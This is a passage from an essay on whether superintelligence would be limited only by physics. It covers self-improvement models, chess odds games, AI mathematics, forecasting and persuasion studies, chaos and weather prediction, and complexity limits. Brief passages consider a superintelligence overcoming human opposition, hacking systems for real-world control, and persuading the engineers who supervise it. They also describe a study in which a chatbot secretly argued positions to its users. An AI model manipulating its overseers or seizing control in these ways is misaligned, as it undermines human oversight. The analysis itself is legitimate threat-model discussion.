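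It is harder to say how far below the ceiling people are. Legg and Hutter suggest that human scores might not be very high, since much of the brain is specialised for processing what the human senses deliver, but nobody has measured them. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The ranking of agents can also change with the programming language used to measure *K*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. That objection is serious because, without the weights based on Occam's razor, there is no agreed way to add up scores across infinitely many environments.

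Another difficulty is that AIXI is defined without any limit on computation. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. This is reasonable as a definition, but a real mind uses resources for every step it computes. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing computing resources for steady gains in intelligence. AIXI therefore shows that the scale of intelligence has a top, but not how close a machine of a given size could get to it.

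### The objection that intelligence is not one quantity

Some critics think there is no single scale of intelligence on which a mind could exceed ours. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in the same year that all intelligence is specialised for particular problems, and that a better brain is only one of the things an agent needs to achieve more. Psychologists have long disagreed about related questions. Legg and Hutter quote Anne Anastasi, who held that intelligence is "not a single, unitary ability", and Arthur Jensen, who held that a general factor runs through all types of performance.

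The best-known reply is a parody. In *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) pretend to prove that no machine could be larger than a person. They argue that "larger" might refer to height, weight, volume or some combination, so the idea of a larger-than-human machine is meaningless. They also argue that people are universally large, because they can always stand on a chair or on one another's shoulders. This parody applies equally to Deutsch's universal explainers. Finally, they add that no machine could be larger than the same machine and a person together.

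The joke exposes the mistake of assuming that intelligence must be reduced to one number before it can be compared. A lorry is larger than a person in height, weight and volume, so it is larger however anyone combines the three. In the same way, a system that did better than people at virtually every task would be more intelligent by any sensible standard. Superintelligence is usually defined as such a system.

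The reply to the argument about people and machines together is less complete. Adding a person always adds size, but it may not improve a team's thinking. Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence as a system that does virtually as well alone as with help from a large group of people. They set this definition aside, partly because people who use powerful AI might keep contributing for a long time. The critics may therefore be right for quite a while that people and machines together do better than machines alone.

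The parody also can't show that anyone will build a machine that exceeds people in every dimension. That is an empirical question that no argument about the word "larger" could settle. The parody's footnotes concede that lamp posts already exceed people in one dimension, and a chess program likewise exceeds them in one mental skill. Kelly's objection still applies to claims about a mind "a thousand times smarter" than a person. Without an agreed scale of intelligence, no one can use the number of operations per second that physics allows beyond the brain's to forecast what such a mind could do.

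More computation may add surprisingly little ability. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examines every line of play needs 35 times the computation to look one move further ahead. With a million times the computation, it can look only about four moves further. Programs became superb because they also learned which lines to ignore. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that brute-force search fails in almost every domain of practical interest, and that the breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently. This weakens any argument that infers ability directly from operations per second. It doesn't show that ability has stopped rising with computation, since more computation also helps researchers find better methods.

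### Ceilings that come sooner

The usual explanation of how a machine would get this far is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. Two 2026 papers examine how fast this could go, and both describe how it could slow down without reaching a physical limit on computation.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a common model in which capability *A* grows at the rate

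d*A*/d*t* = *kAʳ*.

If *r* is greater than 1, capability in the model becomes infinite at a definite date. No one expects that to happen literally, and Ord shows that the model leaves out the generation time, which is how long developers take to put an improvement into a working successor. The improvement speeds up research only after that. If every generation takes six months, a finite period contains only a finite number of generations, and capability stays finite however large each improvement is. If the generations take six months, then three, then one and a half, and so on, infinitely many fit into a single year. Capability can therefore become infinite at a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Ord expects a phase of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

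Progress can still be very fast when the generation time is fixed. Tenfold gains every six months would make a millionfold gain in three years. Ord also points out that many recent models describe AI becoming cheaper to run rather than more intelligent, which is easier to measure but doesn't show how intelligence itself would grow.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the growing difficulty of research. His model uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It divides the boost that each improvement gives to later research by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The length of the cycle also limits the pace. If the number is 2 and a successor takes six months to develop, the extra progress can at most double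 every six months, no matter how many chips or researchers the developer adds. As a research approach nears its limits, the number falls below 1 and the self-amplification stops, though a new design could move those limits. The model identifies what to measure, but it doesn't establish where the limit is, because Burtsev's numerical scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts.

Training data could also run short. Genewein and colleagues report an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade, though AI systems may be able to replace it by generating good data, for example in simulations. The Landauer limit is much further off. The amount of computation that a dollar buys has grown by about 1.5 times a year for six decades. If the number of operations per joule grew at the same rate, chips would take about thirty years to close the 150,000-fold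 gap to that limit. The near-term version of the claim covers a much shorter period, in which the length of the development cycle and the difficulty of the research are likely to matter far more than this physical limit.

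## What extra intelligence buys, task by task

Intelligence far beyond ours would still help much more with some tasks than with others. The third premise of the near-term version, that greater intelligence yields the knowledge of how to perform great feats, may therefore be true of only some feats.

*Headroom* is the distance between human performance at a task and the best performance possible. *Returns to intelligence* are how much results at a task improve with more intelligence. Headroom limits the total return, but a task with plenty of headroom can still have low returns if every small improvement takes an enormous increase in intelligence. Nobody can measure returns exactly, because there is no agreed scale of intelligence. The usual substitute is to compare machines with people of different skill, or newer machines with older ones.

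A superintelligence could play noughts and crosses no better than a careful person. Two players who make no mistakes always draw, and a patient child can learn to make none. A superintelligence would draw every game against that child and could win only against someone careless.

### Chess with a piece missing

Chess leaves far more room for improvement, and ratings give a rough idea of how much. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect about 76 per cent of the points. The best human players are rated a little under 2,900. The novelist Hugh Howey, in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, points out that chess programs passed that level and then improved more slowly somewhere above 3,500. He takes this as a hint that intelligence may have a ceiling.

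The slowdown may have more to do with chess itself. Programs earn those ratings mainly by playing each other from equal starting positions. Chess is very probably a draw with perfect play, so two nearly perfect players will mostly draw, and neither can earn a much higher rating than the other.

Handicap games are a better measure of what superior play can achieve. The stronger side starts without a piece, and the result shows how large a disadvantage it can overcome. Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, has special versions for these games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) gives the score of an early match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament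 in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the results against groups of players. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means that a player starts with three minutes and gains two seconds with every move.

| Leela's missing piece | Opponent | Time limit | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | Won 9.5–4.5 |
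| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (very fast) | Drew the match |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 17 players, from strong amateurs to an international master | 90 min + 30 s | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

These are large handicaps. Between two strong human players, the loss of a knight for nothing usually decides the game.

People do much better against a chess engine when they have more time to think. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin won a match against the engine Leela at the slow "classical" speed with an extra knight, according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Leela scored evenly in the games it started without its king's knight and did worse in those it started without its queen's knight. A Leela Chess Zero estimate after the Jerusalem event was that a fair classical match would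 pit Leela without a rook against an international master rated about 2,400, or without a knight against a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600. When Leela played without a rook, playing at classical speed instead of blitz was worth about 600 rating points to the human players.

Time matters so much because Leela wins by keeping the position so complicated that the opponent eventually overlooks something, and people in a hurry make more mistakes. In Jerusalem, nobody beat it from a rook ahead with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by the chess site Lichess, and some players lost with an accuracy of 90 to 92 per cent. A perfect opponent would win from a rook ahead every time, however well Leela played. How much superior intelligence can achieve in a contest therefore depends on how often the other side makes mistakes.

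A program could do better than these results. In Jerusalem, Leela ran mostly on one home computer, moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Its developers expect the handicap versions to keep improving much faster than programs can in ordinary chess. This counts against Howey's argument, because it suggests that skill can keep rising after ratings from equal positions have levelled off.

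Chess supports one part of the near-term version of the claim quite well, because the results show that a better player can overcome a serious disadvantage. A superintelligence that faced human opposition would start at a disadvantage, since people own the factories and power stations. But in chess both sides know all the rules and can see the whole board. Outside chess, a superintelligence might find actions that its opponents didn't know were possible, or might lose because of a fact it didn't know.

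### Mathematics

Nearly all the work in mathematics is thinking, so it is a good place to look for large gains from extra intelligence, even though it has no opponent whose mistakes a clever player can exploit.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight bound on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). It was 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that the steps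 were valid.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started the search with an easier version of the mathematics, then steered it towards a setting that might let him combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

The proof came within six months of a much less impressive result. In June 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best AI model had scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of problems the models had not seen before, and that AI still fell short of top mathematicians. The two results are not directly comparable, because an expert steered Claude's work on the proof, but the later one shows that the June score was not a ceiling.

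It is less clear how far this work exceeded human ability. On the same day, mathematicians working without AI announced their own proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). If that proof holds up, the problem was within human reach, and the AI's success doesn't by itself show that AI can do much better than the best people.

The range of recent results is better evidence. Genewein and colleagues list results from 2026, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. They also list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers, and one batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. No human mathematician works across so many areas at such a pace. The work is expensive, but Genewein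 and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years.

Extra intelligence helps a lot in mathematics, partly because proofs can be easy to check. Once someone has stated a problem in Lean, a program can check whether a proof is valid, so an AI can try a vast number of ideas and lose only computing time on the failures. Medical researchers have to run trials because no program can reliably distinguish good drugs from bad ones.

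How much extra intelligence helps also depends on what one counts. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a triumph for number theory, but mathematicians have long been working out what would follow if it were true, and a proof wouldn't immediately change much outside mathematics. A superintelligence could prove many theorems and still be unable to build anything.

### Two tasks where people may already be near the limit

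*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most specific case for low returns. The paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, argues that chess gives people the wrong idea about AI. Machines win at chess because it rewards fast calculation in long sequences, and Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks do. Where a real task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

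"AI as Normal Technology" argues that many tasks probably have a high "irreducible error", which is the error that remains because the events themselves are partly random. If people are already close to that limit, a much more intelligent machine can't do much better. The paper predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

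Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions need sharpening. People have well-known minor weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probabilities in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion, and it isn't clear how large an AI lead from these causes would have to be to count against the predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their general thesis later in 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. There is now enough evidence to check the predictions about forecasting and persuasion, which *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, describes as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified".

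### Forecasting

Metaculus, a website where people compete to forecast events, has compared AI with professional forecasters since 2024. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 round, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the organisers hid their answers from the bots. Metaculus then merged the professionals' forecasts into one, and did the same for ten bots picked by their results on the questions the professionals didn't answer.

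On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. If the professionals gave that outcome a 60 per cent chance and the bots gave it 49 per cent, the bots lose by about 20 points.

The bots lost by an average of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap had narrowed to 0.26 points by the summer, which is like the difference between 60 per cent and 59.8 per cent. A gap that small could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

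The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes led the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AFP later reported that AI systems finished first and second in September, and that no AI had won before. A year earlier, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot run by Metaculus had come 37th of 551. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes forecasting bots, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people, but has since changed his mind. However, luck can decide a single contest, and beating people individually is easier than beating a team of professionals.

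Another disputed comparison is between AI and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI has likely matched them on the institute's own set of questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI that relies on market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does. It adds that language models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small.

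Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held up so far. AI has matched or nearly matched teams of trained people, but it has not clearly passed them. Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction may still be wrong.

### What a tie can and can't show

A tie between AI and human forecasters could mean that the world is too random for anyone to do much better. It could also mean that AI is only briefly level with humans as it overtakes them. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that forecasters can only be ranked against each other, because a high success rate means nothing if the questions were easy.

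Some simple mathematics does show that neither team can be at the ceiling. Suppose that two teams give an outcome the probabilities *p* and *q*, and it happens. Then

ln((*p* + *q*) / 2) ≥ (ln *p* + ln *q*) / 2,

and the two sides are equal only if *p* = *q*. On yes-or-no questions, if two teams tie overall but sometimes disagree, someone who averaged their forecasts would therefore beat them both. If one team gives an event 60 per cent and the other gives it 80 per cent, the average of 70 per cent scores 1.0 point above the teams' mean score if the event happens and 5.9 points above it if it doesn't. This guarantees some headroom above the professionals, but perhaps only a few points. How much more there is remains unknown.

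The most direct test would be to increase the intelligence and see whether the score rises. Metaculus came close to this by giving 65 bots the same instructions but different models. GPT-5.1 came top in spring 2026 with 11.3 points. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, and o3, which is much older than either, scored 8.5. These results are consistent with being near a ceiling, but each score is uncertain by plus or minus three or four points, and all the models worked from the same kind of news summary, which may have limited their scores.

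Suppose models become far better at mathematics and programming, and have better sources and more time to think, but still tie with the professionals after several more seasons. The likely explanation would then be that the world limits how well anyone can do. A steady lead of 10 or 20 points would instead mean that people had been well below that limit. The lead would have to last, because with hundreds of bots, some will do well by chance.

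Forecasts can also be compared with market prices. *The copier line* reports that, of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. If a forecaster beat the market year after year, that would show the market was missing something that more intelligence could find. On some questions nobody could do this, for instance because the outcome depends on a chaotic system such as the weather several months ahead.

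Even where forecasting can improve only slightly, a lasting advantage could be worth a great deal in finance, because it can be used over many bets. Someone who makes 10,000 independent even-money bets of equal size, with a 51 per cent chance of winning each, has about a 98 per cent chance of finishing ahead. The same advantage would be much less useful for predicting how one particular government would react to one threat.

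### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion supports Narayanan and Kapoor less well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of people moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further the AI moved it.

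| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the first two experiments, the AI had a larger estimated effect than any of the 275 human persuaders.

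In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for conversations with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested where the AI's advantage came from. It wrote about 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limited AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Each group's persuasiveness closely tracked the number of claims it made, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

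This result partly supports both sides. At equal speed, the best people matched the AI, as one would expect if skilled persuaders are already near the limit of what a given number of words can do, though the tie may also just reflect how good these particular models were. But Narayanan and Kapoor also said that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and here it accounted for the AI's whole advantage over the best people. Any digital mind would almost certainly have that advantage in speed.

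The experiments don't refute the exact prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy doesn't hurt the person who does it, and people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier study, in which the AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. A real test would have to put people at risk of serious harm, and no ethics committee would approve it.

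Most of the effect also wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants made a new donation decision, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

Outside an experiment, the persuader also has to get the conversation started. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 recruits used for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive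 conversation about basic income.

The single conversation raised support for the side it argued by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of secret persuasion raised it by 1 point, which could have been chance, though a more sensitive measure detected a small effect. The researchers had chosen a topic that comes up easily and added features to the platform to encourage economic discussion, but 40 per cent of the users with the secretly persuasive chatbot never saw it mention basic income. Those who did typically read a sentence or two about it in a conversation about something else. Users with this chatbot were also a little more likely to say it was trying to persuade them, and a little less willing to keep using it.

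The models were skilled enough at arguing that, in a separate test, Velez and colleagues found both of the models behind the chatbot could change people's minds about basic income in an open conversation. But they lacked people's attention, and more skill at arguing is of little use when hardly anyone is listening. The result doesn't show the most a superintelligence could do, because a cleverer system might find better openings and the secret instructions were deliberately restrained.

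That is reassuring about elections, where someone has to reach millions of people, but much less so about the few people who might matter most to a superintelligence, such as the engineers who supervise it. Their job would involve talking to it at length every day, and it might need to persuade only one of them.

### Where the returns are high

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that success at chess doesn't carry over to everything. Extra intelligence would probably help little where chance decides the outcome, and a superintelligence couldn't persuade people who wouldn't talk to it. The claim that only physics would limit it is much stronger for tasks that are almost entirely thinking and have answers a computer can check. It is also fairly strong for contests against people who are short of time.

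A superintelligence could concentrate on the tasks where its advantage over people was greatest, so it would not need to be far better at everything. Some of those tasks, such as breaking into computers, give control over things in the real world. Hacking, like mathematics, is mostly thinking. It needs no laboratory, and an attacker can test an attack on a copy of the target and find out in seconds whether it works. Genewein and colleagues list an AI system that found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the software that runs most of the world's servers, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. The skill of finding such flaws would be useful to both attackers and defenders.

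The most dramatic promises and fears involve work whose results, such as a treatment for ageing or a design for a tiny machine, can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. The results in mathematics are a good reason to expect a superintelligence to do the thinking part of this work quickly. The rest would depend on how well it could predict the physical world, and on how long it had to wait for experiments when its predictions failed.

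## Limits on prediction and calculation

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that no mind could calculate the whole future, whatever its computing power, because predictions start from measurements and no measurement is exact. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so even a very small error soon ruins the forecast. Many people imagine that a superintelligence could foresee the future much like the intelligence described by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1814, which knew where everything in nature was and every force at work, and could calculate the whole future from them.

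### Twelve bounces

AI Impacts, the research group that published the essay, calculated how soon prediction fails in a simplified game of pinball. Three round bumpers, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, stand in a triangle with gaps *L* of 5 centimetres between them. The board is flat and frictionless, and the player wants the ball to bounce among the bumpers for as long as possible.

Imagine two launches along parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because a bumper is curved, the two paths strike it where its surface faces in slightly different directions, which differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. Bouncing doubles that difference, so the paths leave the bumper at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other. When they reach the next bumper, they are at least

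(2*L*/*R*) × *d* = 5*d*

apart. Every bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. The table starts from a launch that is accurate to the width of an atom.

| Bounces | Uncertainty in the ball's path |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After twelve bounces the uncertainty is larger than the radius of a bumper, so if one of the two paths hits the middle of the next bumper, the other misses it.

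AI Impacts treats the width of an atom as a limit set by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a more exact position means a less exact velocity. For something as heavy as a pinball, the principle allows much greater precision, roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second. But the exact limit matters less than how quickly the required precision grows. Predicting each extra bounce takes five times the precision, so a launch ten million times more accurate would add only about ten predictable bounces.

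Heninger and Johnson conclude that some abilities have provable limits that apply to any intelligence. A task can leave little room for improvement because it is easy, like noughts and crosses, or because nobody could ever do it well, like predicting the thirtieth bounce. Their conclusion still allows intelligence to be useful in chaotic systems. For example, anyone can predict that January in Paris will be colder than July, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next year. A superintelligence might find more patterns of this kind, though in some chaotic systems even the averages shift unpredictably.

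### Steering without predicting

The pinball calculation gives a limit on how far ahead anyone can predict the ball, not on how well anyone can play. Good players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that sends it back to them, so it spends little time among the bumpers. AI Impacts describes this strategy and takes it as evidence of a ceiling, since the players have to avoid the chaos. Critics who commented on the essay and on the calculation argued instead that a player who can keep the ball in the predictable parts of the table can keep scoring for a very long time, and needs to predict its path only until the next chance to hit it.

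Suppose a camera measures the ball's path to within a tenth of a millimetre. If nobody touches the ball, the prediction fails by the fourth bounce. But if a device nudges the ball back on course before every bounce, with the same precision, each bounce increases the error to only half a millimetre and the device cuts it back to a tenth. This can continue for as long as the game lasts. Engineers use the same principle in experimental fusion reactors, where magnets keep correcting the position of hot gas that would otherwise escape in a fraction of a second.

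Chaos can make a system easier to steer. A small push has large effects later, so a controller that knows which push to make needs very little force. An agent can also often choose a plan that doesn't depend on what it can't predict, just as a farmer who can't predict the rain can install irrigation.

The critics are right that a limit on prediction is not a limit on achievement, but their reply assumes that the agent can keep watching and acting. The device in the example needs a camera and a way to touch the ball, and if either fails, the ball leaves its intended path within a few bounces. Other people may also be pushing, and someone with fast reactions can cancel a nudge before its effects grow. Chaos is therefore a weak objection to the in-principle version of the claim. It is a stronger one to the near-term version, because a superintelligence with few sensors and machines would have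 to rely on long forecasts, which chaos makes unreliable.

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain could make some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, and so make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over anyone. This offers some protection against a plan that depends on exactly what a person will say in three months, but much less against a system that talks to the person every day and can adjust to each reply. Human manipulators already do this without needing to simulate anyone's brain.

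Heninger and Johnson also think that chaos could make it far more difficult, or even impossible, to copy a human brain in software. A copy would fail if it had to predict the original's every move, but it might not need to track the same tiny disturbances if it only had to think as well as the original. After all, even two identical people in slightly different rooms would soon think different thoughts.

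### How far ahead a weather forecast can reach

Weather is a good test of both arguments because it is chaotic and forecasters check their predictions against it every day. The usual view is that forecasts of particular days become useless after about two weeks. A set of online notes, *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, states this view very strongly, claiming that neither better data nor smarter AI can extend forecasts significantly beyond about 14 days.

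Whether that is true depends on how errors grow. If they double every few days whatever their size, there is no final limit, because halving the initial error always buys the same extra time. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose forecasters can see five days ahead, and each time they halve the size of the smallest error they gain half as much time as before, starting with two and a half days. The total is then

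5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 days,

and no measurement, however fine, can take them past it. Some scientists call this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

AI models trained on about 40 years of weather records now outperform the best physics-based simulations on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used one of these models, GraphCast, to look for better starting points for forecasts. For each of 732 dates and times in 2020, they adjusted the estimated state of the atmosphere until GraphCast's run matched the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as the normal errors in such estimates, and they cut the average forecast error at ten days by 86 per cent. In a smaller set of runs with more precise arithmetic, the predictions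 remained useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard.

Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to find the starting points for these runs, so the runs were not forecasts, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to find such starting points in real time. They think the most natural explanation of the results is that large weather patterns are predictable for at least a month.

The steering argument suggests another explanation. A chaotic model responds strongly to small changes, so someone who already knows the target can choose changes that steer the model towards it, even if those changes don't make the starting point more accurate. Vonich and Hakim partly tested this by giving the adjusted starting points to a different model, Pangu-Weather. The error four days ahead fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Some of the improvement therefore seems to be real, and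 some probably compensates for GraphCast's faults. The average adjustment also strengthened the circulation of air in the tropics, which balloon measurements suggest the standard records understate. This supports the explanation that the adjustments made the starting points more accurate.

A second problem is that these AI models seem to lack the mechanism that would impose the two-week limit. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that errors spread to larger scales, as they should, but that very small errors grew too slowly at first. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data, which leave out small and fast-changing features of the weather.

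Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the explanation on a simple artificial atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI trained on all the variables at short intervals reproduced something like the butterfly effect. One trained only on the slow variables, at longer intervals, missed the effect, but its forecast error was about a seventh as large. The official versions of Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version with one-hour steps had errors that grew more realistically, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days, compared with 9.3 days for the version with 24-hour steps.

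GraphCast barely reproduces the butterfly effect, so its month-long runs can't show that the effect sets no limit on forecasting. The case for a limit isn't conclusive either, because it relies heavily on physics-based simulations, which have known faults. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that an AI model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with those simulations. Almost certainly no intelligence could forecast the rain on one street six months ahead, but it remains an open question whether one could forecast the broad weather pattern over a continent four weeks ahead.

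AI models have learned to forecast the weather from 40 years of records, overcoming a supposed limit on forecasting. An earlier estimate was that forecasting from past records alone would require about 10³⁰ years of data. It assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next. AI models need far less data because they learn general rules for how the weather changes.

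A small push in the right place might divert a hurricane weeks later, but choosing the place would take measurements and a model good enough to predict the push's effects. An AI with no better data on the atmosphere than today's forecasters have would not know where to push. It could still prevent much of the harm from hurricanes by strengthening buildings and evacuating people, which takes a few days' warning and a lot of physical work.

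### Limits from mathematics

Chaos limits what a mind can learn about the world. Mathematics also sets limits for a mind that already has all the relevant facts.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program, *H*, existed, anyone could write a program, *D*, that runs *H* to find out whether *D* itself will stop, and then does the opposite of what *H* predicts. *H* would be wrong about *D*, so *H* can't exist.

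Even a superintelligence could not solve the halting problem, so it could never have a method that checked every possible program for faults. But almost nobody needs such a method. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, and a designer can choose to use only programs whose behaviour she can prove, just as an engineer can build a safe bridge without analysing every possible bridge.

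The other famous limit has not been proved. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

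A standard example is a driver who wants a round trip through 60 towns that is shorter than some given distance. Anyone can add up the length of a proposed route, but there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible routes, nearly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. If P and NP are different, no method can solve every case of this problem in a number of steps that stays below a fixed power of the number of towns.

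A proof that a problem's worst cases are hard is little guide to whether a superintelligence could solve the cases it actually met. Good route-finding programs rule out nearly all the routes without examining them, and in 2006 researchers found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points. A driver may not need the shortest route, either. For ordinary distances, a fast method guarantees a route at most 50 per cent longer than the best one, and other methods usually come much closer. For some problems, however, even a fairly good approximation is as hard to find as the exact answer.

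*Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* also discusses the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that, averaged over every possible problem, no search method does better than any other. This theorem needs similar care, because most of those problems have no pattern for a method to use. Real problems have plenty of structure. For instance, nearby places tend to have similar weather, and similar molecules often behave alike.

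### The electrons in salt

Chemistry has a good example of an exact calculation that is out of reach. Since 1926 physicists have had an equation, the Schrödinger equation, that in principle predicts most properties of ordinary materials. Its solution, the wavefunction, has a value for every possible arrangement of all the electrons at once. If a computer divides space into *K* points in each of the three directions, *N* electrons require

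*K*³ᴺ values.

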